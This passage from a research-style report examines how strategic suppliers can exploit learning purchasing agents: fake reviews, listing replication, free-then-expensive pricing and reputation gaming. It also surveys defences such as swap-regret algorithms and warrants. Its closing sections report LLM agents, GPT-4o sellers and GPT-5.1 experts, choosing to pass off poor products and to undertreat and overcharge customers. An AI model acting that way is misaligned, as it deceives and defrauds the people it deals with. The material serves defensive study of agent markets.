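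These results are consistent with those of Braverman and colleagues because the suppliers have different aims and powers. In Feng and colleagues' model, the supplier pays for each distortion from a limited budget. In the 1 and 0.8 example, the supplier profits by holding back value, so it can continue forever. An agent is therefore safer against a seller that buys a hundred fake reviews than against one that slightly shortchanges every order. The agent loses this protection if the seller's budget for fake reviews grows with sales.

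The result also depends on suppliers being unable to damage the best supplier's outcomes. Feng and colleagues note that an attacker who can damage them needs to change outcomes by only a tiny total amount, which grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, to make UCB and epsilon-greedy choose badly most of the time. A seller that can post bad reviews of its rivals is therefore much more dangerous than one that can only praise itself.

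### Listings that promise too much

A listing can attract more interest than the product deserves. In Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, each seller chooses its click rate, the share of viewers who open its listing, by deciding how much to exaggerate. Its quality, which the platform can observe only after a click, stays fixed. The seller wants clicks, while the platform wants clicks that match the quality. In one version, a click rate of *s* and a quality of *μ* give the platform a value of

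*sμ* − 5(*s* − *μ*)².

For a product with a quality of 0.75, the platform prefers a click rate of 0.825, which gives it a value of 0.59. If the seller exaggerates until everyone clicks, the value falls to 0.44.

The platform would have this problem even if it knew every seller's quality. If it always recommends the best product, that product's seller can exaggerate as much as it likes. If the platform also takes click rates into account, the best seller can exaggerate until its listing is no better for the platform than the next best one.

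Kleine Buening and colleagues propose UCB-S, which adds a threat of elimination to UCB. The algorithm estimates a range of plausible values for each seller's click rate and quality. If no plausible quality could justify any plausible click rate, it permanently stops recommending that seller. An honest seller is very unlikely to be eliminated by chance. If UCB-S eliminates every seller, it recommends sellers at random.

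The researchers simulated four sellers with qualities from 0.675 to 0.75 over 20 periods of 50,000 rounds each. All four began with the most exaggerated listings possible and adjusted them after each period to get more clicks. At first, UCB-S did worse than ordinary UCB because it eliminated sellers and had to choose at random. It did much better as the sellers toned down their listings, while sellers under ordinary UCB kept exaggerating. Under UCB-S, the best seller ended up close to the click rate the platform wanted. Weaker sellers exaggerated more because UCB-S recommended them less often and so had less data to detect it.

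The sellers in this simulation learned from being eliminated because each period gave them a fresh start. On a real platform with permanent bans, a seller that misjudged the rule could not try again, and the platform might lose a good product.

The threat of elimination can also help an agent choose one supplier for a long contract after a fixed number of trial orders. In *MESHA* (Li and Zhong, 2026), suppliers can lie about their features, but their trial results depend on their true features. Some of the best existing methods use the reported features to decide which suppliers to test, and they may never test a supplier whose performance seems predictable from the features of several others. Weak suppliers can exploit this by coordinating their false reports so that the best supplier gets no trials.

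MESHA gives every remaining supplier the same number of trials and removes the weaker ones in stages. With eight suppliers and 240 trials, each supplier would get 10 trials, the best four would each get another 20, and the last two would each get another 40. After each stage, MESHA also removes suppliers whose results don't fit their reported features. Li and Zhong prove that in any equilibrium, the chance of picking a clearly inferior supplier falls exponentially as the number of trials grows. But equal testing loses some of the efficiency that reported features would provide if suppliers were honest.

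### One supplier posing as many

Bandit algorithms try every option, so a supplier can win more trial orders by listing the same product many times. Suppose an epsilon-greedy agent places 10% of its orders at random. With five suppliers and one listing each, every supplier gets 2% of all orders from these trials. If one supplier lists its product 96 times and the others still have one listing each, its share rises to 9.6%.

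Shin, Lee and Ok (2021) prove in *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication* that under UCB1, a standard version of UCB, every supplier can always gain by adding more copies. With enough copies of poor products, the agent spends so many orders trying them that its losses grow in proportion to the number of orders.

The proposed solution, hierarchical UCB, first chooses a supplier based on its combined record and then chooses one of that supplier's listings. Extra copies no longer bring a supplier more trials, and they make it harder for the agent to find the supplier's best product. When the worst of five suppliers in a simulation posted 1,000 copies of its product, UCB1 had large losses but hierarchical UCB did not.

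Hierarchical UCB can still fail if good suppliers copy their listings carelessly. In another simulation, the two best suppliers posted ten copies of their best product and 100 of each inferior one, while the other three posted 1,000 copies of everything. Hierarchical UCB had trouble finding the best product among all the copies. A more robust version found it. This version considers only a small random sample of each supplier's listings and uses more orders to try different suppliers. When only bad suppliers post copies, however, it does worse than the original because of the extra trials.

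Both versions assume that suppliers know which of their own products is best. *Replication-proof Bandit Mechanism Design with Bayesian Agents* (Shin, Esmaeili and Hajiaghayi, 2023) shows that hierarchical UCB no longer prevents copying when suppliers don't know this. A supplier with one good and one bad product might copy either, and under UCB the gain from copying the good one can outweigh the loss from copying the bad one. The paper's solution also chooses the supplier first, but it tests every listing a fixed number of times before committing to one.

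This defence creates a different weakness if suppliers can also change their quality. Esmaeili and colleagues point out that a supplier can do excellent work while the agent is testing and poor work once the agent has committed. This can't happen in the copying model, where each product's average quality is fixed. A buyer facing both kinds of gaming would have to keep checking deliveries after choosing a supplier.

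The agent also needs to know which listings belong to the same supplier. Shin, Lee and Ok argue that copying a supplier is much harder than copying a listing, since a platform can require a bank account or a social security number. An agent that buys from independent shops across the web may have no such records to check. It could group shops by the account that receives its payments or the address that ships the goods, which would at least make each false identity harder to set up.

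## How much can a patient counterparty gain from knowing the learning algorithm?

A supplier can hold back value on every delivery. A patient supplier can instead offer excellent terms until the agent has learned to prefer it, then offer worse ones while the agent's averages still reflect the earlier terms. To time the change, the supplier has to predict how the agent will react, which is easier if it knows the agent's learning algorithm.

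Researchers call the agent the learner and the supplier the optimizer. The agent chooses by applying its algorithm to past results. The supplier knows the algorithm and both sides' payoffs, and plans its behaviour over all *T* rounds. The supplier could earn its Stackelberg value in each round by committing to one fixed strategy. The agent is manipulable if the supplier can earn substantially more than that by changing its behaviour over time.

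### Free deliveries first, high prices later

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller that deals repeatedly with one learning buyer. The motivating case is online advertising, where earlier research had found that bidding on Bing was largely consistent with no-regret learning.

In one of their examples, converted here to parcels and euros, an agent decides whether to send each of 1,200 parcels by courier. Courier delivery is worth €25 to the agent for half of the parcels, €50 for a quarter and €100 for the rest, and the courier can't tell which parcels are which. The courier would earn €30,000 whether it charged a fixed price of €25, €50 or €100 per parcel.

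Instead, the courier carries the first 600 parcels for free and then charges €100. For each kind of parcel, the agent keeps a running total of what it has gained from the courier, and it uses the courier until that total falls to zero.

| Worth of a delivery | Parcels | Gain when free | Gain at €100 | Agent stops using the courier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €25 | 600 | €25 | −€75 | After parcel 800 |
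| €50 | 300 | €50 | −€50 | Never |
| €100 | 300 | €100 | €0 | Never |

The courier earns €20,000 on parcels 601 to 800, and another €20,000 on the half of the last 400 that the agent still sends. Its total of €40,000 is a third more than the best fixed price would bring. The principal keeps €15,000, compared with €30,000 at a fixed price of €25. Yet the agent has no regret, because neither always using the courier nor never using it would have done better for any kind of parcel.

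The scheme works because a free delivery from long ago counts as much in the total as an expensive one from yesterday. Weighting them equally seems reasonable to a buyer who doesn't know the courier's plan because, as Braverman and colleagues point out, the buyer can't tell at first whether the high prices are permanent or an anomaly.

The courier also needs the parcels to differ in value. If every delivery were worth €50, charging €100 for half of them would earn the same €60,000 as charging €50 for all. When values differ, one sequence of prices can recover different amounts from different parcels. The courier can take nearly all the value of the deliveries, €60,000 in this example, by offering the agent more options, each with its own good and bad periods. Braverman and colleagues prove that this works against any mean-based algorithm, meaning one that almost never picks an option whose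 past total is well below another's.

A rule against paying more than a delivery is worth only partly protects the agent. Suppose the courier sells a premium service for €50 and a standard service for €25. For the first 400 parcels, the standard service is unavailable, and choosing it costs nothing. After that, it is as good as the premium one. On the €100 parcels, the premium service gains the agent €50 each time from the start, while the standard service gains it €75 each time, but only from parcel 401. The standard service's total gain doesn't catch up until the last parcel, so the agent keeps paying double for the same delivery. The courier earns €35,000, which by Braverman and colleagues' formula is the most any scheme can take from such an agent in the long run.

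They also give an algorithm that removes the seller's advantage. The agent compares its choices for each kind of parcel with its choices for less valuable ones. In the first scheme, this comparison would show that the agent stopped sending the €25 parcels after parcel 800 and would have saved money by doing the same with the €50 parcels. The seller can do no better against this algorithm in the long run than charge the best fixed price.

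### Making a good option look bad

Deng and colleagues extended the analysis from sales to games in general and showed that a supplier can also profit by giving an option a bad record before that option becomes the agent's best choice. In a slightly simplified version of their example, the agent chooses between three options and the supplier between two. Each cell gives the principal's payoff first, then the supplier's.

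| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier plays Top | 0.01, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Supplier plays Bottom | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

The supplier's Stackelberg value is zero. If the supplier plays Bottom more than half the time, the agent's best response is Middle, and the supplier loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, none of the agent's responses gives the supplier a positive average payoff.

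Suppose the supplier plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, while the agent always picks the option with the highest past total. After the first 500 rounds, Left has a total of 5, Right has 0 and Middle has −500. Five rounds later, Left has fallen to zero and the agent moves to Right. Middle would then give the principal 1 per round, but its total doesn't get back to zero until the last round. The agent therefore stays with Right for about 495 rounds, and the supplier earns about 990.

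### Two more algorithms that a supplier can exploit

A deterministic learner, which always makes the same choice after the same history, can do even worse than a mean-based learner. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) shows this with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ.

Suppose each delivery has two boxes, the supplier puts defective parts in one of them, and the agent has time to open only one. The supplier earns 1 if the agent opens the good box and nothing otherwise. If the supplier picks the box for the defective parts at random, it earns an average of 1/2, its Stackelberg value. But if it can run a copy of a deterministic agent, it knows which box the agent will open and earns 1 every time. The agent can protect itself by opening a box at random.

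But random choice isn't enough in every game. Fikioris and colleagues give an example with projected online gradient ascent, an algorithm that gradually shifts its choices towards whatever currently yields more. It has low regret over every stretch of rounds, a stronger guarantee than low regret over the whole record.

Suppose the agent splits each order among three products, and the supplier cuts corners on one of them at a time. The supplier earns the share of the order that goes to that product. The table gives each product's value to the principal.

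| Supplier cuts corners on | Product 1 | Product 2 | Product 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Product 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Product 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The supplier's best fixed strategy is to cut corners on each product equally often, which earns it 1/3 per round. It can earn more by waiting until the agent buys only product 1 and then cutting corners on that product. The agent gradually moves its order to product 2. Once the whole order has moved, the supplier starts cutting corners on product 2, and the agent begins moving to product 3. During each move, the share of the order going to the bad product falls steadily from 1 to 0, so the supplier averages 1/2 per round, or about *T*/2 over *T* rounds instead of *T*/3.

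Fikioris and colleagues simulated 100,000 rounds of this game. Each move took 633 rounds, and the supplier earned 0.498 per round. The agent earned 0.502, almost as much as the 0.503 it would have earned from the best single product.

The supplier's extra profit did not leave the principal worse off, since the principal also earns 1/2 per round under the fixed strategy. Braverman and colleagues leave open whether a buyer can sometimes gain from using an algorithm that the seller can exploit. In the three-product game, though, the agent missed an obvious improvement. It would have earned about 0.75 by replacing every purchase of product 1 with product 2, every purchase of product 2 with product 3, and every purchase of product 3 with product 1.

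### Swap regret and calibrated forecasts

Swap regret measures how much the agent could have gained from the best set of such replacements. Let *a<sub>t</sub>* be the supplier's action in round *t*, *b<sub>t</sub>* the agent's choice and *u* the agent's payoff. A swap rule π assigns a replacement to each option, which may be the option itself. The agent's swap regret is then

max<sub>π</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> [*u*(*a<sub>t</sub>*, π(*b<sub>t</sub>*)) − *u*(*a<sub>t</sub>*, *b<sub>t</sub>*)].

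Ordinary regret is measured using only swap rules that replace every choice with the same option. In Deng and colleagues' example, the agent has no ordinary regret, but its swap regret is about 495 because it would have gained that much by choosing Middle each time it chose Right. An algorithm has no swap regret if its expected swap regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the supplier does.

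Deng and colleagues' proof that such an algorithm holds a supplier to its Stackelberg value in the long run goes as follows:

1. Sort the rounds by what the agent chose. For each option, work out how often the supplier took each of its actions in those rounds.
2. If a different option would have been a better response to that mix of actions, the agent could have gained by swapping. With no swap regret, this can be true of only a vanishing share of rounds.
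3. In the other rounds, the agent's choice was a best response to the supplier's mix. The supplier could have produced the same average result by committing to that mix from the start, so it earned at most its Stackelberg value.

With only two options, any no-regret algorithm also has no swap regret. An agent's gain from making the opposite choice every round is the sum of its gains from always choosing the first option and from always choosing the second, and both are small.

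An agent can keep swap regret low by forecasting what the supplier will do and choosing the best response. The forecasts need to be calibrated, which means that events happen as often as predicted. For example, when the agent predicts a 70% chance that the left box is defective, that box should be defective about 70% of the time. The agent's response is then right for each group of deliveries with the same forecast, so the agent would gain little by swapping that response for another.

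A supplier can exploit forecasts that are right on average over the whole record. Suppose the agent predicts a 51% chance of defects in the left box on odd days and 49% on even days. The supplier puts the defective parts in the right box on odd days and the left box on even days. The forecasts average 50%, which is correct, but the agent opens the wrong box every day. Grouping the deliveries by which box the agent opened reveals the error. To keep forecasts calibrated against a supplier that adapts, the agent has to choose them partly at random.

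### The supplier still moves first

An agent with no swap regret can still get a poor deal, because a supplier can secure almost its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. In the earlier bracket example, supplier A could keep all the agent's business by working carefully on slightly more than half its orders. The agent couldn't do better by switching to supplier B, whose work is worth no more to the principal.

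Similarly, Braverman and colleagues' better algorithm stops the courier from luring the agent with free deliveries, but not from charging a fixed price of €100, which would leave the principal with no gain. A learning algorithm can remove the courier's reward for changing terms over time. To get better terms from the start, the principal needs competing suppliers or a commitment, such as refusing to pay above a set price even when a delivery is worth more.

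### When the agent has a budget

These results assume that the agent's choice in one round doesn't limit its choices in later ones. A budget breaks this assumption because the agent can't spend the same money again later.

Suppose an agent has €500 to spend over 1,000 rounds and can buy one unit per round for €1. Units are worth 2 in the first half. In the second half, they will be worth either 4 or nothing, and the agent can't tell which.

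| Spent in the first half | Shortfall if later units are worth 4 | Shortfall if later units are worth nothing |
|---|---|---|
| €500 | 1,000 | 0 |
| €250 | 500 | 500 |
| €0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The shortfall, or regret, is the gap between what the agent earns and the best it could have done in hindsight. No way of dividing the money guarantees a shortfall below 500, and that limit grows in proportion to the number of rounds. No algorithm can therefore guarantee low regret against every sequence of offers, let alone low swap regret.

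Fikioris and colleagues set two more modest goals. First, the supplier should not be able to earn more in the long run than its budgeted Stackelberg value, which is the most it could earn by committing to a strategy if the agent then responded as well as the agent's budget allowed. (If the supplier has a budget too, the commitment may have two phases, such as spending heavily at first and less later.) Second, the agent should have low regret during any period when the supplier's behaviour follows a fixed pattern. Their algorithm achieves both goals, with errors that grow roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

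In each round, the algorithm forecasts what every option will pay and cost, then chooses the best response that the budget allows. This is often a mix of two options, such as buying the expensive product 40% of the time and nothing otherwise. If the agent has spent too much so far, it skips the round. The algorithm adjusts its forecasts to keep two kinds of error low:

- Response calibration checks that the forecasts were right on average when the agent responded with similar mixes of the same two options. This stops the supplier from exploiting errors that cancel out across different responses.
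- Lagrangian calibration gives more weight to errors about costs when the budget is tight. It stops the agent from repeatedly rejecting options that it could afford.

The second check is necessary because an agent can be safe from manipulation and still choose badly. Suppose its budget is 0.5 per round. Option 1 always costs 0.5 and pays 0.5. Option 2 costs 1 and pays 0.8 on half the days, and is free and pays 0.4 on the rest. Always choosing option 2 would cost 0.5 and pay 0.6 on average. But an agent that forecasts each day as either expensive or free will never choose it. When the forecast is expensive, the agent can afford option 2 only half the time, for an average payoff of 0.4, and when the forecast is free, the payoff is also 0.4. Both are below the 0.5 from option 1, so the agent always takes option 1 and earns 0.1 less per round than it would from always choosing option 2, even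 if its forecasts are right on average.

The algorithm would be hard to use for ordinary purchasing because it assumes that after each round the agent learns what every option would have paid and cost. A bidder in an ad auction can sometimes work this out from the winning price, but a manufacturer that buys brackets from one supplier doesn't learn how other suppliers would have performed. By contrast, Braverman and colleagues' exploitation scheme works even if the buyer sees only the results of its own choices.

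The published procedure also requires heavy computation. In a 1,000-round relationship where the agent has seen ten different combinations of payoffs and costs, it solves 500 million small optimisation problems before each decision. Fikioris and colleagues show that the running time is polynomial, but they do not present the procedure as a practical tool.

Ad auctions allow a much simpler defence. Advertising platforms commonly set bids by multiplying a bidder's value by a single number, which they raise after the bidder has spent too little and lower after it has spent too much. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) proves that a basic version of this method prevents manipulation in second-price auctions, under a mild assumption about the bidders' values. The method works because one number is enough to describe the best response in these auctions. Choosing among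 suppliers that differ in quality, price and delivery time is usually more complicated.

Fikioris and colleagues show that letting the agent save unspent money for later can raise the supplier's Stackelberg value but never lower it. In one of their examples, the supplier offers free rounds in the first half so that the agent can afford expensive ones in the second. This doubles both the supplier's average profit, from 0.25 to 0.5, and the agent's average payoff, from 0.375 to 0.75. Banning savings to limit the supplier's profit would therefore also hurt the principal in this example.

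### What the supplier has to know and compute

So far we have assumed that the supplier knows everything it needs to plan. Deng and colleagues show that against a mean-based agent with three options, the supplier only has to track and steer three running totals. Finding the best sequence of actions is much harder when the agent has many options, because each of the supplier's actions changes the agent's later responses.

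In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) prove that, unless P = NP, no fast method can always find a plan against a multiplicative weights learner that comes within a certain fixed amount per round of the best one. Multiplicative weights is a standard algorithm that picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(η × its total past payoff), where η is the learning rate. The proof builds games in which a plan this close to the best could be used to find a near-best route in a version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the best order in which to visit a set of cities. Finding such a route is NP-hard.

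*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the result to a broad class of mean-based learners. It also shows that letting the supplier mix its actions in each round doesn't make the problem easier.

This difficulty doesn't reliably protect a principal, because the proofs concern the best possible plan in specially constructed games, and a supplier can profit from a plan that is far from the best. The courier needed to change its price only once. Assos and colleagues also note that researchers have found efficient methods for games with two options per side and for auctions and contracts, which are common in procurement.

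Not knowing what the agent's principal wants can limit the supplier more. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) constructs two games that differ only in the agent's payoffs. For any strategy the supplier might use, there is a no-regret algorithm that, in one of the two games, keeps the supplier's payoff well below its Stackelberg value, which is the most it could get by committing to a strategy first.

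This protection disappears if the supplier knows enough about how the agent updates its choices. Zhang and colleagues show that the supplier can then estimate the agent's payoffs in a small share of the rounds and use the estimate for the rest. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a supplier with a simulator that predicts the agent's responses. Against some learners, the number of interactions needed to find a strategy close to the Stackelberg one can grow exponentially with the number of actions. In many games, a sufficiently accurate simulator reduces this to polynomial growth.

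A supplier could roughly simulate an agent by running a copy of the public language model behind it, but relying on a poor simulation is risky. Handina and colleagues prove that a supplier can't, in general, guarantee both near-Stackelberg profit when its prediction of the agent's payoffs is accurate and low regret when that prediction is wrong.

The supplier also has to know how long the relationship will last. If the agent had left after parcel 700, the courier would have earned €10,000, compared with about €17,500 from a fixed price. Long schemes are therefore riskier when the principal can leave without notice.

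The possible gain is smaller in zero-sum games, where one side's profit is the other's loss. Haggling over the price of an order that will go ahead anyway is roughly zero-sum. In these games, the agent's regret directly limits the supplier's extra profit. In *No Coin Left Behind* (2026), Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that a supplier can still collect extra profit on the order of √*T* over *T* rounds against a common family of learners that includes multiplicative weights. For 10,000 rounds, √*T* is 100, or 0.01 per round, before multiplying by a factor that depends on the game. The supplier can profit while the agent is still trying bad options, or keep alternating its strategy so that the agent's adjustments come too late.

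Real agents often work with noisy estimates and learn more slowly as their records grow. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) finds that under these conditions, a supplier that uses the easiest exploit, sticking to one strategy, gains at most a fixed total however long the game lasts. A supplier that keeps adjusting its strategy can still gain on the order of √*T* over *T* rounds at the usual learning rate, if the agent's average response to the noise is exploitable.

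### Several agents facing one platform

Protecting each agent separately may not be enough when several deal with the same counterparty. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers sellers whose pricing algorithms all face one marketplace owner. Purchasing agents that serve different principals on the same platform are in a similar position.

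Collina and colleagues prove that the owner may gain by changing its behaviour over time, even if every algorithm has no swap regret. The algorithms choose independently in each round, but their choices can become linked over many rounds. For example, two of them might both pick option 1 in even rounds and option 2 in odd rounds.

The researchers also construct a set of algorithms that prevent this when everyone uses them, and that don't need shared random numbers. In each round, the algorithms compute a Nash equilibrium of a game among themselves. This is slow in large games, and Collina and colleagues show that no fast alternative exists unless two classes of computing problems that most researchers think are different turn out to be closely related.

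The method also requires each participant to know the others' payoffs. Competing companies would be reluctant to share these payoffs, and competition law may forbid them to. An extended version keeps each participant's swap regret low even if another stops following the method, but the joint protection against the platform holds only while they all cooperate.

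## When does a good track record stop predicting the next delivery?

The courier that carried 600 parcels for free was building a track record to profit from later. A track record is the history of ratings or deliveries that buyers use to judge a supplier. It keeps a supplier honest only if losing it would cost the supplier more than cheating would earn.

Suppose a bracket supplier makes €40 on an honest order and €100 if it secretly uses thin, cheap steel. After each order there is a 90% chance that the agent will need another, and the agent never goes back to a supplier that cheated it. An honest supplier can expect ten orders and €400 in profit, while one that cheats on the first order gets €100. A self-interested supplier therefore stays honest, and its good record correctly predicts its next delivery.

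Each row after the first changes one thing about this example, and each change makes cheating pay.

| What changes | Profit if honest | Profit if it cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €400 | €100 |
| The next order is ten times the usual size | €760 | €1,000 |
| The chance of another order falls to 50% | €80 | €100 |
| The agent finds out only after five orders | €400 | €410 |
| A new name costs €50 | €400 | €500 |

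A supplier can therefore behave well on small orders and cheat on a large one, or cheat when it expects to leave the market. It can also keep cheating until bad ratings appear, which may take months if the defect is a thin bracket that cracks slowly. In the last row, the supplier cheats on every order and buys a new name each time.

That last scheme works only if the agent treats newcomers as well as established suppliers. The agent could distrust all newcomers, but that would also hurt honest ones. Friedman and Resnick (2001) discuss charging an entry fee instead. In the example, any fee above €60 makes honesty the better choice, but a workshop that expects a single €40 order would stay away. They also describe free pseudonyms that their owners can't replace, which standard encryption can provide.

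AI sellers may find it especially easy to take new names. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out that one owner may be able to run several AI agents at once, replace those that have misbehaved and use others to distort the ratings. If resetting an identity is easy enough, the loss of a reputation is only temporary.

Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, note that researchers often tested rating systems against sellers that cheated at random, and show that a motivated cheat can defeat these systems. An agent that buys from anyone with at least 80% good deliveries, for example, will keep buying from a supplier that cheats on every fifth order. Salehi-Abari and White (2010) prove that a cheat can exploit four published trust models forever by choosing the right cycle of good and bad behaviour. No single cycle works forever against a fifth model, AER, where regaining trust takes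 more good behaviour each time.

### What eBay sellers did before they left

Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed the rating histories of eBay sellers. After a seller's first negative rating from a buyer, sales went from growing 5% a week to shrinking 8% a week. Later negative ratings had much less effect on sales, but they arrived 25% faster than the first.

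An earlier draft, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2006), counts neutral ratings as negative. Across its 311 sellers, the first negative came after an average of 241 sales and the second after another 189. The researchers found no sign that buyers had simply become readier to complain once someone else had. The buyers who left second negatives were no more critical of other traders than those who left first ones. A student who compared pairs of comments without knowing their order judged the second one nastier 51% of the time, about as often as chance would predict.

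Cabral and Hortaçsu conclude that the sellers changed their behavior. They argue that a seller works hard to protect a perfect record and has less reason to once it is spoiled. An agent that keeps a running average would barely react to the first bad rating, which lowers a record of 240 good ones from 100% to 99.6%. It should give that rating more weight, because the supplier may now have less to lose.

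The researchers checked their 819 sellers again in January 2004. By then, 152 had made no recent trades and another 104 no longer had a valid account. Among the departed sellers whose records were still available, negative ratings made up 4.38% of the last 25 sales, compared with 1.61% over their whole histories. One seller with 22,755 positive ratings received 11 negatives in its last 25 sales, or 44%.

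The 44% figure comes from one seller. The average departing seller had about one bad rating in its last 25 sales, compared with the 0.4 expected from its history, so most of them did not cheat on many of those sales. Some may have left because of the bad ratings, or an illness or a failed supplier may have caused both the ratings and the departure. But the average excludes sellers with invalid accounts, who may have included some of the worst.

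Sellers could also build a record without selling anything, because eBay users received ratings for purchases too. About 22% of the laptop sellers and 38% of those selling Beanie Babies, a collectible toy, had started mostly as buyers. Many were probably collectors with no plan to cheat. Still, an agent that counts ratings should check what the supplier earned them for.

Ratings help buyers tell good sellers from bad ones. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data and found that 25 transactions are enough to identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time, even though the ratings are biased. But a buyer who has identified a good seller still doesn't know when that seller will stop behaving like one.

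### A market with AI on both sides

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI sellers look for these opportunities without being told to cheat. In its simulated market, TruthMarketTwin, ten sellers and ten buyers traded for ten rounds. OpenAI's GPT-4o played every role, and the researchers ran each version of the market five times. Buyers saw a seller's past ratings and its claims about a product, but learned the true quality only after paying. The platform fixed the prices.

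| What the seller does | Seller's profit per item | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a good product as good | $4 | $4 |
| Sells a poor product as poor | $1 | $1 |
| Sells a poor product as good | $6 | −$4 |

Each seller had $18 to spend on production per round, enough for four good products or nine poor ones. It could earn $16 by making only good products and selling them honestly, or $54 by passing off nine poor products as good. It could also re-enter the market with a clean record.

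In every round, the researchers asked each seller how it would act in five situations. They kept the answers out of the sellers' memory so that the questions wouldn't affect later trading.

| Situation | Sellers that chose to exploit it |
|---|---|
| It is the last round and the record will disappear | 100% |
| The seller can return with a clean record | 63% |
| The market has just opened and buyers have no ratings | 43% |
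| Low prices could quickly build a reputation | 23% |
| Ratings appear after a delay | 16% |

These are answers to hypothetical two-option questions, and some of the wording probably influenced them. In the question about returning, for example, every seller was told that it had many bad reviews because of past fraud, whatever its real record was. Sellers did use the option to return in the market, though, an average of 10.6 times per run, or about once per seller.

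The sellers' behaviour matched their answers less well in the last round. In the runs with ratings alone, they made about 48 poor products in the first round, some of them honestly labelled, and only 10 to 13 in each later round, including the last. If all ten sellers had cheated as much as they could in the last round, they would have made 90.

### Making sellers stake money on their claims

In another version of the market, a seller could back a claim about its product with a warrant, a sum of money it forfeited if the claim proved false. Claiming that a product was good required an $8 warrant. A buyer who received a poor product could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the $8, which turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss.

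Buyers don't need to challenge every false claim for this to work. If they challenge a share *p* of them, cheating with a warrant earns an average of

6 − 8*p*,

which is less than the honest $4 whenever *p* is above one quarter.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Poor products sold as good | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Good products sold as good | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| All sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
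| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |

Buyers gained $709 more with warrants, but only about $127 of this came from the drop in counterfeits. Nearly all the rest came from about 149 additional good products. Much of the benefit therefore came from higher production, since sellers in the market without warrants had left more than a third of their production budget unspent.

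Sellers made $84 on the 14 remaining counterfeits, the full $6 on each, so no seller appears to have lost a stake. Most likely, they sold these products without warrants and buyers bought them anyway. Optional warrants protect only buyers who insist on them. Lei and colleagues show that if buyers refuse to believe any unwarranted claim of high quality, cheats can't sell their counterfeits and honest sellers have a strong reason to offer warrants. An honest seller gets its stake back but must first find the cash for it, which may be hard for a small workshop.

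The size of the improvement is uncertain because GPT-4o is an old model, five runs is a small sample, and the number of counterfeits varied widely between runs. Results also depended heavily on the set-up. Without warrants, sellers listed about 132 counterfeits per run in the experiment with the survey questions, but only 7 to 10 when they could send each other messages. Sellers may have feared for their reputations, but buyers had so much money that every listed product sold, so a bad rating never lost a seller any sales.

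The researchers also sent the sellers messages about financial trouble. Warrants cut counterfeits from 7.4 to zero when the message described higher platform fees, and from 9.6 to 1.0 when it described a loan payment. When it described a price war, counterfeits fell only from 9.8 to 8.0, well within the variation between runs. Lei and colleagues suggest that warrants are weakest when falling prices reduce honest profits. But prices in the simulation were fixed, so the sellers were reacting only to the message. By the formula above, a real price cut would lower honest and dishonest profits equally, and buyers would still need to challenge only a quarter of false claims. The protection would weaken if the stake shrank along with the price.

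### Buyers that keep going back

Warrants also work only if someone can establish whether a claim was true. This is hard for what economists call credence goods, where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. A driver whose car runs again after an expensive repair may never learn that a cheap one would have been enough.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play four experts and four customers for 16 rounds. Each customer had an equal chance of a big or a small problem, and solving it was worth 10. A treatment that solved either problem cost the expert 6, and one that solved only small problems cost 2. Experts set their prices and could charge for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one. Customers could stay out of the market and earn 1.6 per round.

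An expert who always gives the cheap treatment solves the problem half the time. A customer who pays that expert a price *p* gets 5 − *p* on average, and does better to stay out if *p* is above 3.4. The experts' higher price, which dishonest ones charged for either treatment, was mostly between 4 and 6. When Erlei and Meub told the experts to maximise their own income, nearly all of them planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. Yet almost every customer was buying by the fourth round. The customers looked at how low the prices were and gave little thought to the incentives those prices created for the expert.

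Erlei and Meub then simulated 15 markets where customers could recognise individual experts from earlier rounds and 15 where they couldn't. With self-interested experts, recognition made customers worse off. They earned a total of 55 over the 16 rounds, compared with 160 when experts were anonymous and the 102 they would have earned if they had all stayed out of the market. When experts had no stated goal, customers did better with recognition, earning 184 compared with 103 without it. These experts were slightly less likely to undertreat customers who could recognise them, but most still intended to.

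Experts in this game undertreat big problems less often when customers can recognise them. In an earlier experiment with human players, they undertreated 73% of big problems when they were anonymous and 64% when they were recognisable. The figures for GPT-5.1 without a stated goal were nearly 100% and 87%. Standard theory predicts that reputation will have no effect, because everyone knows when the game ends. An expert has no reason to protect its reputation in round 16, the last, so customers expect fraud then regardless of its record. That removes the reason to protect its reputation in round 15, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

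Despite the fraud, AI customers usually earned more than human customers. Competition pushed prices lower, and more customers took part. AI customers earned slightly less only in the market where experts were self-interested and customers could recognise them. AI customers also tended to choose the same experts, with about three customers for each active expert instead of 1.5, so an expert that attracted them could cheat most of the market at once.

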